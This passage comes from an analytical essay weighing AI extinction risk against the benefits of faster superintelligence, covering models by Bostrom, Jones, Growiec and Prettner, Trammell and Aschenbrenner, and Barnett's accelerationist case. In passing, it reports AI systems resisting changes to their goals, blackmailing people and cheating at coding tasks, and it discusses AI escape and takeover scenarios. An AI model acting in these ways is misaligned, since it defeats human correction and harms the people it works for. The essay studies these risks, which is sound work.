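That advice depends on two assumptions. The first is that the burst of safety progress will be just as large if researchers skip the ten years of groundwork, but in Gan's main scenario early research is worth the most. The second is that almost all of the danger comes at deployment, so a company can study AGI fairly safely in the laboratory for a year. If AGI could escape or deceive its developers during that year, reaching AGI quickly would be much less attractive. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, for instance because weaker systems help people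 make bioweapons. In a scenario with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, doubling the ordinary death rate after AGI arrives cuts the best pause from about nine months to under four months. This calculation covers dangers that a pause prolongs, but not danger from the AGI being studied.

Bostrom also models the case where nobody knows the starting risk but researchers can test for it. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the results can lengthen or shorten the best pause. With AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress beforehand, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Deciding in advance how to respond to the evidence is therefore better than fixing a launch date, provided the people in charge would really hold back after a bad result.

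Actual pauses may go much worse than the ones in these models. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for this to happen. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It might exempt the military, or move development to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps when it ends. Enforcement might require a dangerous amount of state power, and a temporary halt might become permanent.

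He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and he worries more about it lasting too long. A strictly enforced international ban would prevent development from moving elsewhere, but would also be the most likely to become permanent.

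One commenter objected that most of this list describes failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is a fair point about what advocates of a pause want, but they can't be sure of getting it, so the calculation should still include the chance of failure.

Bostrom's model would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls during the wait and the recommended wait gets shorter. Another commenter thought it might, since a new population could recommend a three-year wait every year. But Bostrom notes that if the people actually in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put the launch off.

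### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The 97% figure drew much of the criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says that p(doom) could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then approve of killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that he doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level, and it leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. His reply answers the charge that he endorses the gamble, but it also means that the 97% figure by itself can't be used to argue for launching.

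Other critics rejected the person-affecting view, at least in the form the paper gives it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the analysis combines it with an impoverished idea of what is good for people, because living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of life-years leaves out both wishes. Habryka called the view sociopathic and argued that, under it, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that the view is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying by itself. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being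 indifferent to extinction.

Even modest concern for future people can greatly change the advice. One commenter asked what would happen if living people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Living people can then expect 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. The same sacrifice reduces the risk far less when the starting estimate is low. At a starting risk of 1%, it allows a wait of about four and a half years, which removes less than half a percentage point of risk.

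Bostrom also says little about how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, though he accepts that it would matter. He thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting that long would then harm living people about as much as waiting less than ten years does now. He tries many different rates of safety progress but, as one commenter complained, never estimates the chance of such a medical breakthrough. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. He also agreed that the person-affecting view would favor much slower AI development if people became safe both individually and collectively.

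The models also assume that no outcome is worse than death. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, names this as one of the paper's main weaknesses and suggests that most people can at least imagine a permanent victory for their political enemies. If some launches led to lives worse than death, the cutoffs would fall. The person-affecting view would count that harm in full because living people would suffer it.

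In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances and accuses Bostrom of writing himself a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will take Bostrom's paper as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. When a LessWrong commenter raised a similar worry, Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper this way and said that staying on message had never been his strength. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

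Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. The surgery comparison is open to this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that people can study the tradeoffs without settling who should decide, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimates to make a choice. That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent, because someone could accept every number in the paper and still think that no company has the right to launch.

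## Acceptable risk when growth and future generations count

In Bostrom's 2026 models, successful AI benefits people mainly by letting them live longer. Many supporters of fast AI also expect it to make everyone much richer, and most people care at least a little about future generations. Greater wealth justifies a large risk only for people who would still value extra money once they were very rich. Concern for future generations can favor either caution or speed.

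### Trading extinction risk for growth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides whether society should adopt advanced AI. Without AI, each person's consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies as soon as society adopts it. The planner adds up everyone's well-being over time, counts later years for somewhat less, and adopts AI if that raises the expected total. If U is the total when everyone survives, the risk cutoff is:

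cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

To work out U, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. He assumes a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

He also needs a figure for risk aversion, which economists write as gamma (γ). Gamma measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half its previous level if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

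These differences in gamma determine whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives. Suppose being dead scores 0 and a year of life at today's average consumption scores 6. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds another 0.7, without limit. If gamma is 2, the score is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it can never exceed 7. If gamma is 3, the limit is 6.5. Someone with a gamma of 2 or 3 already gets most of the benefit that wealth can provide, and would be risking 6 points a year to gain at most 1.

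For any gamma above 1, the full formula is:

U = L / (d + m) − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (d + m + (γ − 1)g)]

L is the ceiling, m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and d is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets d and m at 1% each. If gamma is 2, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

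| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Two people who both put p(doom) at 5% could therefore want opposite policies. If they expect AI to bring 10% growth and nothing else, the one with a gamma of 1 should favor adopting it and the one with a gamma of 3 should oppose it. A discovery about AI safety would settle their disagreement only if it moved their estimate below 1.9% or above 35%.

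But they would agree if they both expected AI to halve the death rate. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so the cutoff rises above 25% even when gamma is 3. With Bostrom's much lower death rate of 0.07%, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 50% at a gamma of 2. Someone this averse to risk who still accepts a p(doom) of 10% or 20% must be counting on medicine, because no amount of economic growth would be enough.

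Jones points out that poorer people should be willing to accept more risk, since extra consumption benefits them more. At a gamma of 2, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% for someone who consumes half the US average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. The people who make decisions about AI are mostly rich, so by this reasoning they should be more cautious than the world's poor would want.

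Small differences in the estimated risk can matter as much as gamma. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep going as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 10%/1% = 10. That value is 6 today and rises as people get richer. If gamma is 1, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and society has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society shouldn't start at all with either gamma.

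Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be much worse, and he accepts that their view could lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to wait until the risk stops falling before applying the cutoff.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four steps. They ask whether anyone builds AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people (p₁), whether it takes over the important decisions (p₂), whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, whether it fails to correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful (p₄). That gives:

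p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The economy grows explosively only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. The best outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, therefore requires a takeover by an AI that has good goals and can correct them. People with similar p(doom)s can give cornucopia very different chances. Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% has a p(doom) of 19% and a 6% chance of cornucopia. In another of their illustrations, someone is certain that powerful AI is coming, puts a takeover at 80%, and puts each of the two failures at 10%. That person has a p(doom) of 15% but a 65% chance of cornucopia, so they have far more to gain from going ahead.

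Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner would accept for cornucopia. In their baseline, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75% without one. If extinction would be immediate, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. This cutoff rises to 45% at a gamma of 1 and falls to about 0.001% at a gamma of 2. Even LeCun's 2024 figure of "below 0.01%" might exceed the lower cutoff.

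The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, a loss that far away counts as 0.28% of the same loss today, which is why the two limits match. If the danger kept rising as the economy grew and the AI did nothing about it, the planner would never go ahead.

The 0.28% cutoff is much lower than the roughly 10% that Jones's formula gives at a gamma of 1.5. Most of the gap comes from the different values of life in the two models. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using Jones's value in their baseline, with nothing else changed, would raise the cutoff to about 16%. They may be right that society should be very cautious, but 0.28% reflects an extraordinarily high value of life as well as the "realistic" risk aversion they describe.

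This problem affects their findings on safety spending less, because those use a gamma of 1, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption in their model. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, but in an economy growing by 30% a year, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25%, leaving people roughly one year behind.

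Growiec and Prettner link this last case to LeCun's low estimate, but the two 1% risks assume that AI has already taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance. An overall risk of 0.01% would justify spending perhaps 0.1% or 0.2% of consumption, which is tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe could therefore oppose any slowdown and still support a large safety budget.

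### Why extinction outweighs delay for longtermists

Few people would be comfortable with a rule that accepts certain extinction in 196 years. Longtermists would reject it outright, because they believe effects on the very many people who might live in the far future matter greatly, and perhaps most.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, gave one of the best-known arguments for putting safety ahead of speed. With very advanced technology, a vast number of people could live happily in the reachable parts of the universe. Each year of delay in developing that technology therefore loses an enormous amount of well-being, but this is only a tiny fraction of the whole future that extinction would destroy. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximize the probability that people eventually settle the universe rather than how soon they do so.

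Suppose civilization could flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would then lose about a billionth of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.0000001 percentage points. The threshold in Riggs's test was about 0.75 points. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.01% could reason that removing just a hundredth of that risk would justify a delay of a thousand years. On this argument, a low estimate does not justify hurrying for a longtermist, as long as delay lowers the total risk at all.

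If AI doesn't lengthen life, the cutoff in Jones's model also falls toward zero as the planner gives more weight to the future, even for infinite wealth. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can have the opposite effect. In one example, Jones sets d at −0.45%, and the cutoff for infinite wealth rises to about 91% at a gamma of 2 or 3. The cutoff is this high because d + m is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI worth roughly 11 times as much. Jones holds the birth rate fixed in this example, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If he instead fixes the number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results depend on AI being the only way to lengthen life. If people could eventually do so without taking the risk, a longtermist would prefer to wait.

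### Barnett's objections to the longtermist argument

Matthew Barnett, the accelerationist whose 4% estimate came up earlier, gives two reasons for not applying Bostrom's argument to AI. The first is that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone might leave Earth without intelligent life and the universe empty, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, build its own civilization and perhaps spread through space. Barnett agrees that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But he argues that if machines filled the future in humanity's place, there would be no astronomical loss, and the decision would depend on the risks and benefits to people living now.

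The usual answer is that a future full of machines might contain nothing of value. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilization that keeps growing after it has optimized consciousness away. Barnett thinks this worry rests on an unjustified belief that only biological brains can produce minds that matter. But even if machines could be conscious, the AI that took over might not be, or it might fill the universe with something worthless, such as the paperclips it makes in one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios. According to an EA Forum reference page, people now usually use Bostrom's term "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space, rather than a delayed one.

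Barnett's first objection also makes little practical difference unless he is very confident in it. If there is a 90% chance that a machine civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and a 10% chance that it would be worthless, the expected loss is still a tenth of an astronomical number. The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay rises only from 0.0000001 to 0.000001 percentage points.

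His second objection is stronger. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so he sees no reason to trust anyone's claims about the next billion. When people decide about wars or medical treatment, they don't accept devastating losses now for benefits in the distant future, and he doesn't think they should for AI. He also argues that delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to machine rule. Longtermists who favor delay would have to show that it puts the world on a permanently better path.

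The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing policy, because no later decision can reverse extinction. If machines are bound to take over eventually, their goals at that point are what matter, and a delay could give researchers time to influence those goals. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI would resist changes to its goals because any change would work against its current ones, and they cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude behaved in this way. If goals do become fixed, a few years of safety research could have effects that last as long as the machines do. Barnett can fairly reply that this remains speculative, and one experiment on a language model is weak evidence for a claim about the whole future.

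People who agree with Barnett about the far future can still count some people who aren't alive yet. If births continue at about 130 million a year, another 13 billion people will be born over the next century. Counting them along with the eight billion people alive now would lower the threshold in Riggs's test from 0.75 points to about 0.3. That makes a year's delay easier to justify, but someone with a very low p(doom) would still have good reason to reject a long delay.

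### When faster growth makes civilization safer

Bostrom (2003) argued for whatever pace of development makes survival most likely, which people usually take to be a slow one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it is often a fast one. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, so it runs some risk of catastrophe every year. If technology stopped advancing forever, that yearly risk would never go away, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

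In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. Doubling the speed of growth halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total risk. This is true even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the current one, because society has to pass through them anyway. But faster growth improves the chance of long-term survival only if technology eventually becomes safe enough to make that survival possible.

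Their second model gives a reason to expect that. In it, a planner can lower the yearly risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society adopts risky technology because it badly needs the income. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends a growing share of its income on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safe period start sooner.

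Long-term survival is possible in this model only if gamma is above 1. Below that, people keep valuing extra consumption so highly that they never spend enough on safety. A high gamma therefore makes growth in general safer, even though it also makes Jones's planner refuse to gamble on AI for the sake of growth.

The benefit from speed is real but small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the current yearly risk at 0.1%, a conventional figure, and choose numbers that give a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so a single year adds a little less than 0.07 points. If delaying AI for a year also delayed everything else by a year, the delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than this to be worthwhile. Greenblatt expects a well-timed pause to cut it by far more. But for someone whose p(doom) is below 0.07%, such a delay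 would reduce safety more than it could improve it. So a longtermist with a very low estimate can have a reason to speed up AI, if doing so brings a safer world closer.

That condition can fail if AI advances faster than the things that make it safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers the case where everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, which resembles what supporters of pacing fear, safety measures improve at a fixed rate however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

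Speed may also be dangerous in itself. The models above cover what Gan calls state hazard, the danger of living with a given level of technology. If the danger comes from each new step instead, going faster lowers the total risk only if it makes each step less dangerous. If developers double their speed and the yearly risk also doubles, they face the same total risk in half the time. If the yearly risk more than doubles, perhaps because they have less time to test each system, the total rises. Good policy can offset some of this risk, because a single safety measure, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates this advantage.

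In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, took this to mean that people escape risk by going faster and that slowing down doesn't reduce it in the long run. But the passage it quotes allows for a speed beyond which going faster adds more danger than it removes. The 2024 version also says plainly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer.

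The good effects of wealth also depend on governments using it sensibly. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an early version of the model, in which consumption caused the risk. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of his paper, he thought technology was a more plausible cause, and that without the link to consumption there was little reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology raises the risk, and they believe it now withstands his criticism.

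A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the problem that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's new model doesn't remove this problem, because its planner has no rivals. If competition between the United States and China keeps either of them from spending its new wealth on safety, faster growth could bring dangerous technology sooner without the caution that growth is supposed to produce.

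## The case for acceleration from negligible risk

Most people who want AI quickly do so because they think it is very unlikely to kill everyone and likely to do a great deal of good, not because of a theory about the far future. Matthew Barnett has defended this view in more detail than almost anyone. He co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do people's jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote when they launched the company that automating all labor could create vast abundance and that they wanted to bring this about "as soon as possible".

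Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives a case that comes down to five claims:

1. AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.
2. Delaying AI would hardly lower that risk.
3. Technologies become safe mainly because people use them widely, find out what goes wrong and fix it.
4. Advanced AI would bring enormous benefits to billions of people alive today, through better medicine and greater wealth.
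5. Governments should leave people free to innovate unless they have a strong reason to interfere.

Barnett also gives little weight to the distant future, because he thinks nobody can predict it. When a LessWrong user told him that the rest of his position assumed a low risk, he agreed that his case "depends in large part on the risk being low".

A low risk estimate is enough by itself to justify acceleration only if it is very low. By Riggs's test, the estimate must be below about 0.75% to justify rejecting a year's delay, and Barnett's own estimate is 4%. Barnett has also written that acceleration looks like the sensible personal choice for anyone who puts the risk below about 15%. At 15%, a year's delay would pass Riggs's test if it removed a twentieth of the risk. So at the higher end of what Barnett calls low, his argument depends mostly on the claim that delay would barely reduce the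 risk.

### The delays Barnett would accept

Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. But he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime from diseases and age-related decline that AI might have cured.

Barnett's figure is about 50% too high. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year, 620 million people would die in a decade. Accidents and violence cause about 7% of deaths, but the yearly total will rise as the world's population ages, and these two corrections roughly cancel out. Disease and aging would therefore kill a little over 600 million people. Even this number assumes that AI would have saved all of them.

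The error doesn't change either of his answers. Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, far fewer than would be lost to a ten-year wait. Lowering it by ten points saves 820 million, while about 62 million would be lost to the one-year delay. Someone who cares more about humanity's future might still favor the ten-year wait. Greenblatt guessed that the common-sense threshold was a 0.1-point reduction in risk per year of delay, and by that standard waiting ten years for one point is an even trade.

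Barnett's two examples are also far apart. In one, each year of delay lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and in the other by a tenth of a point. Most people who argue about a pause expect something in between. Barnett would accept the first trade, but he estimates the risk at 4%, so no delay could lower it by ten points.

### Why Barnett expects so little danger

Barnett and his co-founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explained their low estimate in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems motives nobody can predict, much as evolution happened to give people a taste for ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that its brain learns during its life, whereas training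 directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually comes to share the moral views of the surrounding culture.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list cases of AI models that blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the cases suggest human rather than alien motives. But a superintelligence with the motives of a human blackmailer could still be dangerous.

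Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that such behavior is rare, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. They compare suspecting that AI is only pretending to be friendly to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. Both are possible, but nobody should believe either without specific evidence.

The comparison works well against people who are nearly certain of doom. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is 4% rather than 20%, because people have long experience with coworkers but none with AI systems far more capable than themselves. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a main point of dispute in Erdil's debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was how much people can infer about later models from the good behavior of current ones.

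Barnett argues from the history of technology that delay is useless. Planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale and engineers fixed the problems that appeared. He thinks language models have improved in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method fails for superintelligence, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI won't jump from helpless to unstoppable. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend some time at a similar level of power, when people can still correct them.

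The length of that period matters a great deal. Erdil told Patel there is a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AI will enter a feedback loop of self-improvement and make about ten years of progress in six months. Companies would then have very little time to find and fix problems. If Erdil's range is right, an overall p(doom) of 4% requires the chance of catastrophe in that scenario to be at most 20–40%, even if every other scenario is safe.

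Delay can also lower the risk in ways unrelated to learning from users. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants the leading laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his argument that without such a pause, China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it, leaving the company unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

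### Other routes to the same conclusion

Marc Andreessen relies less on evidence about how AI behaves. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing with desires. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he added the moral claim that because AI can save lives, deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". If the risk were zero, as he said in 2024, delay would gain nothing and any benefit would be a reason not to wait. But AI's lack of desires wouldn't make the risk zero, since a computer worm has no desires either and can still spread while people try to stop it.

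The founders of e/acc want intelligence to spread whether or not it is human, so their conclusion wouldn't change much if they learned that AI was dangerous, whereas Barnett's would.

Yann LeCun puts the risk near zero partly because he thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to build AI systems around goals and guardrails they choose. In May 2024, he also wrote that it made no sense to worry urgently about controlling superhuman AI before anyone had a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. He compared this to worrying in 1925 about the safety of jet airliners. He was no more worried in October 2026, but the comparison is much harder to defend now. Christiano, for instance, gives a one-in-three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down.

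LeCun's two reasons have different implications for how fast to develop AI. If AI is safe because it is weak, it can't cure aging either, and people lose little by waiting for something better. Barnett similarly says that any AI capable of killing everyone would be just as capable of helping them. An AI that could invent deadly nanotechnology could also use nanotechnology to treat disease. A low risk estimate is a strong reason to hurry only for someone who expects AI to be both powerful and well behaved.

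The founders of Mechanize add that nobody can stop AI for good. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone decides. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. Countries can restrict nuclear power because they have other sources of energy, but several have built nuclear weapons, which have no real substitute. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be like the weapons, because a country without it would quickly fall behind.

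Kulveit objects that this ignores people's ability to coordinate and the possibility that they will get better at it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that societies can still choose which technologies to develop first. Even if full automation is inevitable, it could arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Barnett and his co-founders accept that governments may be able to delay it. To justify preferring the earlier date, they need to show that automation will go well. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a writer who shares much of their determinism complains that they spend only a paragraph and a half on that question and offer no evidence.

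Some opponents of a pause worry instead that it might prevent superintelligence from ever arriving. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, grants that the risk is moderate but argues that a pause would scare off investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to believe that superintelligence would never arrive, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that valuable. Anyone who thinks AI is inevitable should also expect a pause to end, though it might still last too long for people who are old today.

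Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his latest position is milder than Mechanize's launch statement. In the November 2026 debate, he argued that it was too early to pause. He also agreed with Kokotajlo that the world needs a sensible plan for superintelligence, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if the plan may require a global treaty. Someone who thinks a pause is premature could support one later, but even the weaker form of accelerationism rules that out.

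### What has to be true for acceleration to follow

A low estimate supports leaving AI development alone if the benefits lost by waiting would outweigh the safety gained. It supports speeding development up only if doing so also adds little danger. The case for subsidies further requires that public money would bring the benefits sooner and do more good there than elsewhere. *You Better Mechanize*, a critical review of an interview with the founders of Mechanize, similarly concludes that their decision to start the company made sense given their beliefs, including that AGI was fairly far off, that its problems would be remarkably easy to solve and that acceleration wouldn't make them harder.

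Delaying AI may do less harm than Barnett assumes. An EA Forum commenter suggested speeding up specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that medicine depends on much more than discoveries. Extra research money in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He was arguing for general-purpose AI, which could help build those industries too. But if factories and clinical trials would hold up new treatments anyway, getting AI a year later might delay the treatments by much less than a year.

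If p(doom) is 1% and a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, or 0.1 points, the delay is worthwhile if it postpones AI's cures by less than about seven weeks, but not if it postpones them by the full year. So a low estimate doesn't justify rejecting a delay that would postpone the cures only briefly. At 0.01%, the ceiling LeCun gave in 2024, the delay would be worthwhile only if it postponed the cures by less than half a day. Someone with an estimate that low who counts only living people can reject almost any delay without knowing exactly how long it would postpone the cures.

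Speeding up is harder to defend than refusing to slow down. That people learn about AI by using it is a good reason to release today's models, but a poor reason to hurry their successors. Another EA Forum commenter agreed with Barnett that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast, and asked how fast he thought AI should go. If companies replace their models every six months instead of every year, people have half as long to discover what is wrong with each one. Barnett could fairly answer that more users will find many faults sooner. But that doesn't help with harms that take years to appear, and courts and legislatures don't work faster because a product has more users.

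Barnett accepts that acceleration may sometimes be right even if it slightly raises the risk of extinction, because it could save more lives than it endangers. This is consistent with his values, but it requires an estimate of how much risk acceleration would add. His claim that delay hardly lowers the risk doesn't provide one.

The presumption of liberty also supports leaving AI alone more strongly than it supports speeding it up. For example, it gives no reason to make taxpayers fund data centers. Barnett argues that society-wide caution requires coercion, and doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialize more cautiously. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science, said a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is a serious objection to a strict worldwide ban, whatever someone's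 p(doom), but a much weaker one to rules for the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a LessWrong user argued that regulators who slow medical progress are failing to help patients, not harming them. Barnett replied that a government enforcing a pause is like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head, which is fundamentally different from merely choosing not to advance medicine. By that standard, a government does nothing wrong if it neither blocks AI nor funds it.

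Large benefits can weaken the case for subsidies. When they launched Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues valued the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year. Companies that hope to earn a small share of that already have a strong incentive to move quickly, so subsidies might do little to speed up development. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen similarly wanted governments neither to obstruct nor to assist startups.

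The case for deregulation depends on which rule is being removed. If the risk is negligible, a government should scrap rules that delay data centers without protecting anyone. But Barnett's examples of technologies that became safe through use also involved regulation. Two crashes showed that the Boeing 737 MAX had to be taken out of service, and the US authorities grounded it for 20 months while Boeing fixed it.

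## Low estimates without support for acceleration

LeCun and Barnett both think AI is unlikely to kill everyone, and Barnett wants companies to build it quickly. Many other people who give low estimates want regulation or slower progress. The disagreement depends partly on why people think the risk is low. They may expect AI to stay weak, alignment to be easy, or institutions to catch problems in time.

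Suppose three people all have a p(doom) of 1%. Each got that number by multiplying the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, the chance that such an AI has dangerous goals, and the chance that institutions then fail to stop it.

| Reason for the low estimate | AI becomes powerful | Its goals are dangerous | Institutions fail | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will stay weak | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1% |
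| Alignment will be easy | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Institutions will cope | 100% | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The person who expects weak AI has little to gain from speed, because they see only a 5% chance that AI will be strong enough to provide the cures in Riggs's test. This lowers the expected loss from a year's delay from 0.75 percentage points to under 0.04, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least a twenty-seventh of the risk. For the person who expects easy alignment, it would have to remove at least three-quarters.

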